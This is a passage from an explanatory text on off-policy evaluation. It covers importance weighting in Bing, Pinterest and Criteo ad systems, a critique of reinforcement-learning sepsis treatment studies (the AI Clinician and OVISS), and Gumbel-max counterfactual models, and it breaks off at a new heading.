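The Bing experiment estimated the effect of different reserves "without incurring user or advertiser reactions". Bottou and colleagues call this the isolation assumption, which treats every page as a separate trial with no effect on later ones. The assumption is false in the long run, because users who see too many irrelevant ads learn to ignore them or switch to another search engine, and advertisers change their bids when their returns change. An algorithm that relied on the short-term estimate could fill pages with ads and predict a rise in revenue while driving users away.

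The check with lower reserves could not have detected this problem, because Bing assigned each page view to a group at random, regardless of the user. The same person could get lower reserves on one search and normal ones on the next. The researchers chose this design to fit the isolation assumption. The close match is good evidence that the weighting works, but the check did not measure how people would respond to months of lower reserves.

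To limit the damage, they recommend also tracking signs of satisfaction, such as human judges' ratings of the ads' relevance. They prefer to maximise the total value that advertisers get from clicks rather than Bing's revenue, because an algorithm cannot increase that value just by raising prices.

The researchers also worked out how advertisers would adjust their bids after a very small change in the system. They assumed that advertisers were already making their best bids, inferred from those bids how much a click was worth to each advertiser, and then calculated the new best bids. This method works only for advertisers whose ads appear often enough. Studying users' reactions would require separate experiments, which the researchers left for future work.

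### Searching for the best policy

Testing another policy on the existing records takes only computing time, so an algorithm can try thousands of policies and keep the one with the highest estimate. That estimate will usually be too optimistic, like the estimated time for the best-looking of the robot's ten identical routes. Importance weighting makes the problem worse because the errors are largest for policies that differ most from the behaviour policy. The search therefore tends to choose a policy with few relevant records.

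Bottou and colleagues maximised the clipped estimate, which assigns zero value to poorly explored decisions. They used this method to tune Bing's auctions with 12 million pages recorded over four weeks. For each group of queries, the algorithm set a reserve and the weight of click estimates relative to bids, subject to a limit on the average number of mainline ads.

Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, also take into account how uncertain each estimate is. They choose the policy with the highest value of

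clipped estimate − λ · √(Var / n)

where Var is the variance of the weighted rewards, so that the square root is the standard error, and λ sets how much it counts. With λ = 1, a policy with an estimate of 0.80 clicks per page and a standard error of 0.30 scores 0.50. It loses to a policy with an estimate of 0.70 and a standard error of 0.05, which scores 0.65. This is a form of pessimism.

They also point out a problem with recording losses instead of rewards. If all losses are positive, a policy that avoids every action in the records gets only zero weights, so its estimated loss is zero, which looks perfect. Shifting the losses to run from −1 to 0 solves this, because zero is then the worst possible score.

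Swaminathan and Joachims tested the method on four collections of items with known labels. A weak program labelled the items partly at random, and the records showed only how many labels it got wrong. On a collection with 22 possible labels, the weak program made 3.4 errors per item. A policy learned with clipped weights alone made 2.8 errors, and one learned with the variance penalty made 2.2. On another collection, the penalty reduced errors only from 0.921 to 0.918. When the researchers made the weak program almost deterministic, the learned policy did no better than always using the labels that program was most likely to choose.

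Doubly robust estimation makes the estimates themselves less noisy. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, combine the weights with a model r̂ that predicts the reward of each action:

(1/n) Σ [ r̂(xᵢ, π) + wᵢ · (yᵢ − r̂(xᵢ, aᵢ)) ]

The first term is the reward the model predicts for the target policy on that page. The second corrects this prediction using the model's error on the action the system took, so the weights now multiply only the errors.

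For example, suppose that every page gets one click whatever the reserve, and that the engine happens to draw the low reserve on two of five pages instead of one. The ordinary weighted estimate is (3 × 0.5 + 2 × 3) / 5 = 1.5 clicks per page, although the true value is 1. A model that predicts one click per page makes no errors, so the doubly robust estimate is 1. The method cannot remove the randomness in the clicks themselves, and where there are no records it relies entirely on the model.

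The estimate is called doubly robust because it is right on average if either the reward model or the assumed probabilities of the recorded actions are right. If both are wrong, the bias is the average of the product of their errors. Suppose a page gets 0.5 clicks on average, the model predicts 0.6, and the assumed probabilities are wrong by 10 per cent. The model alone is off by 0.1 and weighting alone by 0.05, but the doubly robust estimate is off by 0.01. Bottou and colleagues use the same formula, with the reward model as one more part of their causal model.

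### When an action has many parts

These methods still work poorly when there are very many possible actions. Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods*, published records of 103 million banner ads from the advertising company Criteo. Each banner showed one to six products, which the system had chosen partly at random. Every possible banner had some chance of appearing, so in principle overlap was full.

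But the probabilities of a banner's parts multiply to give the probability of the whole banner. One divided by that probability determines how large the weights can get. It averaged 12 for banners with one product and 3.5 billion for banners with six. (Weights multiply in the same way over long sequences of decisions, such as a course of medical treatment.) When the researchers evaluated a policy of choosing two products completely at random, the weights averaged 0.93 instead of 1, which suggests that the sample had missed some rare pages with very large weights. They compared learning methods only on banners with one product.

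### Tests on live users

Companies that use these methods on live systems therefore tend to let the policy choose from a short list of actions. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender System*, did this at Pinterest, a site for finding and saving images. Their policy chooses the reserve and the other settings of the ad ranking formula separately for each request. To collect data, they applied a randomly chosen combination of settings, out of 1,000, to at most 0.5 per cent of requests. They had first sampled combinations close to the existing settings, but this left too few examples further away, so they made all combinations equally likely. This also let them train the policy without importance weights.

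In a live test, the click rate rose by 9.7 per cent in the ad traffic that the policy controlled and by 1.6 per cent across the platform. The researchers consider even half a per cent substantial. Revenue from the traffic the policy controlled did not change significantly. The results depended heavily on the reward used in training. When the researchers trained a policy on estimated revenue alone, revenue rose by 0.2 per cent, but the click rate fell by 0.7 per cent and the rate of purchases and similar actions fell by 6.3 per cent.

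Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping*, compared predictions with live results on Pinterest's main recommendations page. Their policy sets two weights in the ranking formula, one for items the user is likely to save and one for showing items related to others. For 1.25 per cent of requests, they chose the weights at random from 49 combinations. To evaluate a policy, they averaged the results of the requests where the random combination matched the policy's choice. With equally likely combinations, this average equals the importance-weighted estimate divided by the average weight. They then tested three policies on live users for two weeks.

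| Policy | Saves, predicted | Saves, live | Related items shown, predicted | Related items shown, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours saves | +2.77% | +2.26% | −0.30% | −0.21% |
| Balanced | +1.46% | +1.35% | +0.41% | −0.04% |
| Favours related items | +0.31% | +0.66% | +1.18% | +0.30% |

The predictions ranked the three policies correctly on both measures but overestimated related items for two of them. The policy that favoured related items also increased by 0.13 per cent the share of successful sessions, in which a user takes at least one important positive action.

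In a second test with different policies for different groups of users, the predictions for the least active users were worse. These users' saves were predicted to rise by 4.9, 3.1 and 0.7 per cent under three policies, but in live use they rose by 1.7 per cent under the first and fell by 1.4 and 2.4 per cent under the other two. The correlation between predicted and live results was still 0.93, because the predictions ranked the policies correctly. Correlation is a poor guide here because a company also needs to know whether the new policy is better than its current one.

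Live tests are therefore still necessary, but importance weights can make them faster. In *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation*, Jeunen (2026) observes that when the old and new policies would show a user the same thing, the result adds noise but no information about the difference between them. The proposed estimate multiplies each result by the difference between the two policies' probabilities of taking that action, divided by the action's overall probability in the test. If two deterministic policies agree on 90 per cent of pages, those pages get zero weight, and the test needs only about a tenth as much traffic if the remaining pages are about equally noisy. Jeunen proves that the variance is never higher than in the usual comparison of group averages.

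Both Pinterest policies learned from immediate results, and both teams leave long-term effects to future work. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (Lee, Dash and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly a short-term measure can fail. At the online marketplace Thumbtack, where the researchers work, the result that matters, such as a purchase or booking, can come weeks after a notification, so a program that chooses notifications has to learn from a faster measure. In a simulation, the researchers built a fast measure that had a correlation of 0.77 with the real goal across individual users but ranked the messages in the opposite order. The policy that did best on the fast measure did 50 per cent worse on the real goal than random choice. Better weights would not have helped, because the error was in the measure used as the reward.

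A live test does not fully remove the isolation assumption either. A two-week test may be too short for users to change their habits. An advertising test can apply different policies to two groups of users, but the same advertisers usually bid in both groups. Bottou and colleagues thought it was probably impossible to control for users and advertisers at the same time.

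## Treating septic shock, where the logged decisions were never randomised

Bing's engineers knew the probability of every reserve in their records because they had programmed those probabilities themselves. Doctors instead have reasons for giving a drug to one patient and not another, and hospital records often leave out some of those reasons. Researchers have still tried to learn better treatment policies from these records, especially for sepsis, a severe infection that causes organs to fail. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023) cites a World Health Organization estimate of 11 million sepsis-related deaths in 2017.

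In septic shock, the patient's blood pressure drops dangerously. Doctors give intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. They normally start with norepinephrine and may add a second drug, vasopressin, if the pressure stays low. Randomised trials offer little guidance on when to add it, and practice varies widely.

### From patient records to states, actions and rewards

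*Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* (Liu, See and colleagues, 2020) explains how intensive-care records fit the framework of reinforcement learning. The state is the patient's condition, summarised by data such as age, vital signs and laboratory results. The action is the treatment over the next few hours, and the reward usually depends on whether the patient survives. Each hospital stay becomes a sequence of states and actions. The clinicians' habits are the behaviour policy, and the algorithm searches for a target policy with a higher expected return.

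This works only if the state contains everything about the patient's past that affects the future (the Markov assumption), and if patients who got different treatments in the same state were otherwise alike. The delivery robot's records violated the second condition when the porter used the side corridor only if no shift was changing.

### The AI Clinician

The 2018 paper *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* describes a system that recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors every four hours. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues built the system in five steps.

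1. They collected 48 variables for each four-hour period from 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston hospital. A clustering algorithm sorted these snapshots into 750 groups, and each group became a state.
2. They divided the doses of fluids and of vasopressors into five levels each, which gave 25 possible actions.
3. A patient who was alive after 90 days earned a reward of +100, and one who had died earned −100.
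4. They counted how often each action in each state led to each next state, leaving out transitions that occurred fewer than five times.
5. They used policy iteration to find the best policy for a patient who moves between states with those frequencies.

The researchers repeated this 500 times with different groupings and kept the policy whose estimated value had the highest lower confidence limit on patients held back from training. They then tested it on records of 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units. They estimated the value of the clinicians' policy at 56.9 and that of the AI policy at 84.5. The AI recommended less fluid and more vasopressor, which patients would have received 30 per cent of the time instead of 17.

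The second estimate is suspiciously high. If 92 patients in 100 survive and 8 die, the average reward is 84 even without discounting, so a value of 84.5 implies a death rate below 8 per cent. In the test records, 16 per cent of patients died in hospital. The new policy would therefore have to prevent about half of all deaths by changing only the doses of drugs that doctors already use.

Komorowski and colleagues also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to those the AI recommended. But this comparison partly separates patients who needed a drug from those who did not. Clinicians' vasopressor doses were close to the AI's 58 per cent of the time, but patients received vasopressors only 17 per cent of the time, so at least 41 of those 58 percentage points came from periods when the patient was getting no vasopressor.

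*Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) raised a different objection, which *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) summarises. Among the sickest patients, common treatments reliably have low values because most of these patients die. Rare treatments have noisy values, and some look good by chance, so the algorithm may learn to recommend something dangerous.

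For example, suppose that 80 per cent of patients in some state die whatever the treatment, and that ten rare treatments have each been given to five patients in that state. Each treatment has a 26 per cent chance of having two or more survivors, which would make it look at least twice as good as it is. There is a 95 per cent chance that this happens for at least one of the ten. Leaving out transitions seen fewer than five times helps, but five patients are too few to remove the problem.

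### How weights multiply over a course of treatment

Komorowski and colleagues estimated the value of their policy with importance weights. At Bing, each page involved one decision and had one weight. A patient's treatment involves many decisions, so the weight for the whole sequence is the product of the weights at each step:

w = [π(a₁ | s₁) / μ(a₁ | s₁)] × [π(a₂ | s₂) / μ(a₂ | s₂)] × … × [π(a_T | s_T) / μ(a_T | s_T)]

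Suppose clinicians choose between two doses by coin flip every hour, and the target policy gives the higher dose with probability 0.75. The weight for one hour is 0.75 / 0.5 = 1.5 if the patient got the higher dose and 0.5 if the patient got the lower one. A patient who got the higher dose for 20 hours would have a weight of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. A patient who got the lower dose for all 20 hours would have a weight of about one millionth.

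The effective sample size measures how much information is left. It is the number of equally weighted patients who would give an equally precise estimate, and the usual approximation is

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

In this example, the squared weight averages (1.5² + 0.5²) / 2 = 1.25 for one hour and 1.25²⁰, or about 87, for 20 hours. The weights themselves average 1, so the effective sample size for 10,000 patients is about 10,000 / 87 = 115 after 20 hours and about one after 40.

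Most medical studies use weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

Σ wᵢ · Gᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where Gᵢ is the patient's return. As Yu and Huang explain, this makes the estimate less variable but introduces a bias, which disappears as the amount of data grows. The bias can be serious when the effective sample is small. If one patient has nearly all the weight, the estimate is simply that patient's result.

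The AI Clinician's policy was deterministic, so a single departure from it would have reduced a patient's weight to zero. Komorowski and colleagues avoided this by evaluating a softened version that takes the recommended action 99 per cent of the time. If the other 24 actions share the remaining 1 per cent equally, each departure still makes a patient's treatment about 2,400 times less probable under the softened policy. The estimate therefore depends mostly on patients whom clinicians treated almost exactly as the AI would have.

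Hospitals also have no record of μ, the probability that a clinician would choose each treatment, so researchers have to estimate it. Errors in these estimates multiply too. If the estimated probabilities are 10 per cent too low at each of 20 steps, the final weight is about eight times too large.

### OVISS and the timing of vasopressin

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), studied the narrower decision of when to add vasopressin for a patient already receiving norepinephrine. They used records of 14,453 patients from 232 American hospitals. They derived a rule for this decision from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals, then tested it on 628 other patients from those hospitals and 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals elsewhere.

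The state combined fixed information about the patient with 14 variables that the researchers updated every hour for up to 120 hours. These included the time since shock began, the norepinephrine dose, blood pressure, lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood during shock) and the SOFA score, which rates organ failure from 0 to 24. The only decision was whether to start vasopressin.

In The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review for intensive-care clinicians, Hrishee Vaidya lists the rewards:

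- −20 if the patient died
- +1 for each hour survived
- +3 if the SOFA score fell over the next six hours
- +1 if lactate fell over the next six hours
- +1 if low blood pressure recovered to at least 65 over the next four hours
- +1 if the norepinephrine dose fell over the next four hours

The researchers used fitted Q-iteration, an algorithm that begins with rough values for starting vasopressin and for waiting. For each recorded hour, it adds the reward that followed to the discounted value of the better option an hour later. It then fits new values to these totals and repeats the process. Vaidya points out that the algorithm can choose an action that no clinician ever took in a similar state, and that it applied no penalty (known as pessimism) for doing so.

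The resulting rule differed greatly from what clinicians did. The table gives the results for the 10,217 patients from outside California, with medians for those who started vasopressin.

| | Clinicians | OVISS rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Hours since shock began | 5 | 4 |
| Norepinephrine dose (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| SOFA score | 9 | 7 |

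Using weighted importance sampling, Kalimouttou and colleagues estimated that the rule's average reward was 31 points higher than the clinicians' (95 per cent confidence interval 15 to 52). On the 628 held-back California patients, the difference was 15 points, but the interval ran from −48 to 129.

The second evaluation compared deaths between patients whose care matched the rule in a given hour and those whose care did not, after adjusting for recorded differences. Patients whose care matched had lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 0.73 to 0.91). If that ratio applied to a whole hospital stay, a death rate of 40 per cent would fall to 35 per cent.

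In *ABC’S of AI*, Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) describe the 0.81 as the reduction projected if the rule had guided treatment. But it is a difference between two groups of patients whom doctors treated as they saw fit. It predicts the rule's effect only if the adjustment removed every other relevant difference between the groups.

The rule also overlapped little with what clinicians did. Clinicians gave vasopressin at some point to 2,362 of the patients for whom the rule recommended it, but started it in the recommended hour for only 338, about 4 per cent of all the patients the rule would have treated. An example shows why exact matches are so rare. If clinicians start the drug with a probability of 5 per cent each hour and a policy always starts it in the fourth hour, the chance of a match is 0.95³ × 0.05, or 4.3 per cent. Only about 43 patients in 1,000 would count towards the estimate,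 each with a weight of about 23.

The odds ratio uses more of the data because it counts matches hour by hour. It still gives large weights to patients who got unusual treatment for their condition. The researchers capped these weights, but Vaidya notes that they did not report how many they capped, which makes it hard to judge the resulting bias.

### How much hidden confounding would explain the result

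Nobody can adjust for a factor that the records leave out, but researchers can calculate how strong such a factor would have to be. The epidemiologists Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced a measure of this in 2017, called the E-value. It is the risk ratio that a hidden confounder would need with both the treatment and the outcome to explain a result completely. (If one of the two links is weaker, the other has to be stronger.)

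For OVISS, the calculation starts from the odds ratio of 0.81.

1. Odds ratios overstate differences in risk when an outcome is common, as death is here. Taking the square root gives an approximate risk ratio of √0.81 = 0.90.
2. The formula needs a ratio above 1, so the next step is to invert it: RR = 1 / 0.90 = 1.11.
3. A confounder with a risk ratio of E for both links can create an apparent effect of at most E² / (2E − 1). Setting this equal to RR and solving for E gives

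E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)) = 1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11) = 1.46

Kalimouttou and colleagues report this value. Suppose vasopressin timing makes no difference, but late antibiotics make death 1.46 times as likely. If every patient whose care departed from the rule got antibiotics late, and 68 per cent of those whose care matched it did, the matching group would still have a risk ratio of 0.90.

A much weaker confounder would be enough to make the result statistically inconclusive. The same calculation for the upper end of the confidence interval, 0.91, gives an E-value of only 1.27.

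Plausible confounders include the source of the infection and when doctors brought it under control, neither of which OVISS recorded. Murray and colleagues add antibiotics, culture results and other vasopressors to the list. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* says more generally that an evaluation must take into account any information clinicians used. Kalimouttou and colleagues themselves suggest that early vasopressin may be a sign of more vigilant care, and acknowledge that confounding may have obscured the true effects.

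Another of their results suggests that confounding is a real problem. Patients whose care matched the rule had less than half the odds of needing a machine to replace their kidney function (odds ratio 0.47). *Adjunctive Vasopressors and Short-Term Mortality in Adults with Septic Shock* (Bauer, Wieruszewski and colleagues, 2025) pooled eight randomised trials and found that adding a second vasopressor reduced this risk by only about 8 per cent. The trials included several drugs and did not test the OVISS timing, so the comparison is rough. Still, better timing seems unlikely to have several times the effect of the drug itself.

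The researchers did look for signs of confounding. When they added information about hospitals and intensive care units for the Pennsylvania patients, the odds ratio was 0.87 (0.75 to 1.01), which is in the same direction but no longer conclusive. They also checked whether following the rule appeared to affect whether patients died in odd-numbered or even-numbered hours, which it could not influence, and found no such effect. This check can reveal certain faults in the analysis, but it could not detect the effect of vigilant care, because vigilance does not influence whether a patient dies in an odd-numbered hour either.

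### Rewards, missing history and weak comparisons

Murray and colleagues use OVISS to show clinicians how to read such studies. They praise its external validation and many sensitivity analyses and say they are not trying to settle which methods the researchers should have chosen, but their criticisms are substantial.

They object that the sizes of the rewards have no empirical basis and that small rewards can add up to more than the penalty for death. Vaidya gives the example of a patient who leaves intensive care alive after 24 hours and another who dies there after 44 hours. Ignoring the other rewards, the first earns 24 points and the second earns 44 − 20 = 24. With the study's discount factor of 0.99 per hour, the patient who dies scores slightly higher, 22.8 points against 21.4.

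Kalimouttou and colleagues got mixed results when they tested other settings. When they reduced the discount factor to 0.95, the odds ratio for death changed to 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11). The association was no longer statistically significant when they used two-hour steps or weighted the parts of the reward equally. Murray and colleagues would have preferred the opposite of equal weights, a test in which avoiding death always outweighed the smaller rewards. They also suggest trying discount factors of 0.5 to 0.7 to separate the short-term effects of treatment from the long-term ones.

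Another criticism is state aliasing, where the state leaves out information the model needs to distinguish between situations that call for different actions. Two patients might start on the same norepinephrine dose and be on the same dose ten hours later, although one's dose has been falling for hours and the other's has been rising. A doctor would see that the second patient is getting worse. A model that sees only the starting and current values would treat them alike, unless another measurement revealed the difference. Murray and colleagues recommend adding recent trends and earlier treatments to the state.

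They also consider the comparisons too easy. The study compared the rule with three simple ones:

- start when lactate exceeds 4
- start when norepinephrine exceeds 0.7
- start when blood pressure is below 65 more than 12 hours after shock began

All three are later than usual practice and did worse than the clinicians. Murray and colleagues suggest thresholds of 2 for lactate, 0.25 for norepinephrine and 6 hours. The thresholds matter because the OVISS rule gives vasopressin to nearly nine patients in ten. If a simple instruction to start early did just as well, hospitals would not need a learned policy.

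The researchers came closest to such a comparison in their checks for confounding. They tested a rule of starting vasopressin in every patient two hours after shock began, and found no association with mortality (odds ratio 1.10, from 0.94 to 1.30). This is some evidence that the learned rule does more than recommend early treatment, but a test of a single early rule is weak support for that conclusion.

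### What randomised trials have found

Randomised trials of vasopressin-type drugs have found at most a small effect on survival. Murray and colleagues cite a pooled relative risk of death of 0.95, with a confidence interval of 0.87 to 1.04. They conclude that the benefit in OVISS was larger than expected and call for caution.

The two figures are closer than they look, because one is an odds ratio and the other a relative risk. A fall in the death rate from 40 to 35 per cent is a relative risk of about 0.88, which is just inside the trials' confidence interval. The trials also compared giving the drug with not giving it, often to very sick patients, so they could have missed a benefit that depends on giving it at the right time.

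A randomised trial gives this idea some support. *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock* summarises the trial, VASST, which assigned 778 patients to norepinephrine with or without vasopressin. Vasopressin did not improve survival overall, but among patients with less severe shock, 26.5 per cent of those who received it died within 28 days, compared with 35.7 per cent of those given norepinephrine alone. Kalimouttou and colleagues cite this result in support of their rule, although the difference in vasopressin's effect between the two severity groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10).

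Direct evidence on timing is less encouraging. *Early vasopressin plus norepinephrine* (2025) combines six studies, only two of them randomised trials, with 1,167 patients in total. Early vasopressin shortened hospital stays by 4.5 days but did not reduce deaths.

### Tests in other hospitals and on new patients

By the study's own measures, the OVISS rule transferred well from California to other hospitals, even though practice varied widely. Clinicians gave vasopressin to 20 per cent of patients in one database and 48 per cent in another. In the Pennsylvania hospitals they typically waited until the norepinephrine dose reached 0.6, compared with 0.14 in California. A rule fitted only to practice in the California hospitals would probably have transferred poorly.

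But external validation does not remove confounding that the hospitals share. If vigilant doctors in every hospital start both vasopressin and antibiotics earlier, the same misleading association will appear in every database. Murray and colleagues also doubt that researchers can reliably identify septic shock in two of the three outside databases.

Other researchers have made the learned policy itself more cautious. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Ventilator Settings for Patients on Invasive Mechanical Ventilation*, trained a model to imitate clinicians, then allowed their policy to choose only settings that clinicians were reasonably likely to use. They trained the policy on 21,595 intensive-care stays from one database and tested it on 5,105 from another. They predicted lower mortality in both, though this evaluation, too, used only past records. Staying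 close to existing practice reduces the risk from rare actions but does not address hidden confounders.

None of these studies used its learned policy to treat patients. Komorowski and colleagues wrote that their system would need clinical trials, as did Kalimouttou and colleagues. In March 2026, Murray and colleagues still listed the lack of prospective testing as a limitation of OVISS.

A large trial is examining a simpler version of the question. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparison of two fixed thresholds at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. Each hospital alternates monthly between recommending vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches 0.1 µg/kg/min and recommending it when the dose reaches 0.4. The researchers chose each hospital's starting threshold at random. BiotechHunter's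 copy of the trial's registry entry, *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial*, lists completion dates of July 2026 for the main measurements and December 2027 for the whole study.

The researchers planned for about 2,050 patients, enough for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 33.0 to 27.6 per cent. An odds ratio of 0.81 would mean a smaller fall, to 28.5 per cent, and the trial would have about a two-in-three chance of detecting it. A negative result would be evidence against the OVISS prediction but would not rule it out.

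A positive result would support earlier vasopressin in general, but it would not show that hospitals need the OVISS rule to decide who gets it. Researchers could test this afterwards by applying the rule to the trial's records. If the rule identifies the right patients, those it would have treated early should benefit more from the lower threshold than the rest. A doctor's unrecorded reasons could not explain the difference, because the monthly schedule set the threshold.

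## What would have happened to this patient, and why data alone may not say

The sepsis studies evaluated their policies by averages over thousands of patients. A doctor cannot check such an average against her own experience, but she can read one patient's chart and judge whether a different treatment would have helped. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) proposes a way to use that judgment. For each recorded patient, a program predicts how the illness would have progressed under the learned policy. Experts then review the cases in which the policy is predicted to have done much better than the doctors.

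### What the charts revealed

Oberst and Sontag tried this on a simple sepsis simulator, where they could measure how well a policy really performed. A simulated patient has four vital signs: heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose. At each step the doctor can switch antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation on or off. The patient dies if three or more vital signs are out of range at once, and goes home when all four are normal and all treatment has stopped. One patient in five has diabetes, which makes glucose fluctuate more.

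The simulated doctors knew everything about the patient and chose the best action 95 per cent of the time. The researchers recorded 1,000 patients treated this way, deleted glucose and diabetes from the records, and learned a model and a target policy from what was left. The target policy looked better than the doctors under both weighted importance sampling and simulation with the learned model, but it did much worse than the doctors when the researchers ran it on new simulated patients.

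The counterfactual predictions came from the same model, and their average was just as optimistic. But the researchers could now sort the patients by generating five alternative courses for each one and comparing the most common result with what had happened. About 10 per cent of the patients had died but, according to the model, would have lived under the new policy.

The mistake was visible in the chart of one of these patients. The policy would have stopped all treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low, yet in all five alternative courses the model predicted, the patient soon went home. In the records, stopping treatment when the other three vital signs were normal had usually led to discharge, because glucose problems were rare. The doctors could also see the glucose level and consider it before stopping treatment, but the learned model did not include it, which made it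 a hidden confounder.

The researchers had made the model treat any action missing from the records as fatal, but this didn't help because doctors often stopped treatment, so the records included that action. The review worked because the chart included glucose measurements, which the model lacked. Without them, a reviewer would have seen only a plausible recovery. The example also shows the method under favorable conditions, since the researchers knew what they had hidden and no outside doctors took part.

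### Two treatments that each work half the time

The simulated policy failed because its model had the wrong probabilities, but even the right probabilities do not determine what would have happened to one patient. Suppose a large randomised trial compares treatments A and B, and half the patients on each recover. Two very different structural causal models fit this result.

| Patients who would recover | Same-patients model | Opposite-patients model |
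|---|---|---|
| On both treatments | 50% | 0% |
| On neither | 50% | 0% |
| Only on A | 0% | 50% |
| Only on B | 0% | 50% |

If a patient received A and died, the same-patients model implies that she would have died on B too, while the opposite-patients model implies that B would have saved her. A bigger trial cannot show which model is right, because each patient gets only one treatment and the trial measures only the two recovery rates.

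Mixtures of the two models also fit the trial data. If a share q of patients would recover on both treatments, then 0.5 − q would recover only on B. Half of all patients die on A, so the chance that B would have saved this patient is (0.5 − q) / 0.5 = 1 − 2q. Any q from 0 to 0.5 is consistent with the trial, so this chance could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (2022) describes such a family of models for causes and effects that take two values.

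The problem also arises when treatment is a dose and health is a score. De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, imagines a trial in which average health is 7.8 at a dose of 4 and 9.7 at a dose of 6. Alice took the lower dose and scored 5. Two models reproduce every result of the trial but give different scores for her on the higher dose. In one, patients keep their rank when the dose changes, and she would have scored 6.9. In the other, the ranks reverse, so that the patients who do worst on one dose do best on the other, and she would have scored 12.6.

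De Lara calls the choice between such models "arbitrary and unfalsifiable" and wants analysts to state it separately from what experiments can test. The statistician Philip Dawid went further in 2000, calling such claims metaphysical and recommending that causal analysis stick to the effects of actions. "Arbitrary" seems too strong for medicine. If A and B are two brands of the same drug, the same-patients model is far more plausible, though the reason to think so comes from chemistry rather than the trial.

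An agent designed only to maximize average survival doesn't need to know what would have happened to a particular patient, because it can improve its policy from averages alone. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) gives a case where this knowledge matters. Half of all patients survive a disease without treatment. One treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, so 80 per cent survive. A second treatment cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent through an allergic reaction. The survival rates are the same, but half of the allergic patients would have recovered without treatment, so 10 per cent of all patients given the second treatment die when they would otherwise have lived. A doctor who puts avoiding harm first would choose the first treatment if she knew this.

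### The Gumbel-max model

To generate a single alternative course for each patient, Oberst and Sontag had to choose a causal model. They chose one in which the next state is the j with the highest value of

log P(j | s, a) + g_j, where g_j = −log(−log u_j)

and each u_j is a separate random number between 0 and 1. Every possible next state gets a score. Likely states start with a higher one, and the noise g_j, which follows a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, can lift an unlikely state above them. The shape of that curve ensures that each state wins with exactly the probability P(j | s, a).

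The three steps of abduction, action and prediction are then easy to carry out. The program draws many sets of noise and keeps those in which the recorded state wins. It then replaces the probabilities with those of the alternative action and checks which state wins with the same noise.

Suppose 50 per cent of patients survive on one treatment and 80 per cent on another, and a patient has died on the first. Under the Gumbel-max model, she would have had a 60 per cent chance of surviving on the second. Of every 100 patients, under this model, the second treatment would save the 50 who survive on the first and 30 of the 50 who die on it.

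Oberst and Sontag chose this model because it satisfies a condition they call counterfactual stability. Let p_i be the probability of outcome i under the recorded action and p′_i its probability under the alternative. If outcome i happened, and

p′_i / p_i ≥ p′_j / p_j,

then outcome j would not have happened under the alternative action. In other words, the result can change from i to j only if the alternative makes j more likely relative to i.

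They illustrate the condition with four outcomes that have probabilities of 25, 25, 30 and 20 per cent under the recorded action and 0, 25, 25 and 50 per cent under another. A simple model lays the outcomes end to end on a line from 0 to 1, gives each a segment as long as its probability, and picks a random point. Outcome 2 happened, so the point must have been between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the other action, that range corresponds to outcome 3 if the segments are in numerical order, but to outcome 4 if the segments for outcomes 3 and 4 are swapped. Stability rules out outcome 3, because its probability fell while that of outcome 2 stayed the same.

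### Why stability is an assumption

Stability has strong consequences. If two treatments each work half the time, the ratios are all equal, so switching treatments can't change any patient's result. Stability therefore selects the same-patients model, even if one treatment is an operation and the other a course of tablets. Nothing in the data supports that choice. Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that the Gumbel-max model can't be distinguished "based on data alone" from any other model that gives the same probabilities.

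Stability can also permit results it seems designed to prevent. *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models* (Haugh and Singal, 2022) describes a disease with three outcomes: bad, better and best. Their probabilities are 20, 30 and 50 per cent without treatment, and 20, 20 and 60 per cent with it. Suppose doctors know that the treatment never makes anyone worse, and an untreated patient had the "better" outcome. Stability still allows that this patient would have had the "bad" outcome with treatment, because treatment makes "better" less likely and leaves the probability of "bad" unchanged.

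The Gumbel-max model is also not the only model that satisfies stability. Oberst and Sontag left open whether any others did in general, and Haugh and Singal showed that some do. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) explains that the Gumbel-max model becomes the only option if we also assume that each outcome's score is a fixed number plus its own independent noise. This assumption, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, needs a justification too.

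*Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (Lorberbom and Maddison, 2021) instead chooses, from a larger family of models, the one whose estimates of treatment effects vary least. This makes the estimates more precise, but it doesn't make the model more likely to be true.

### The best alternative with few changes

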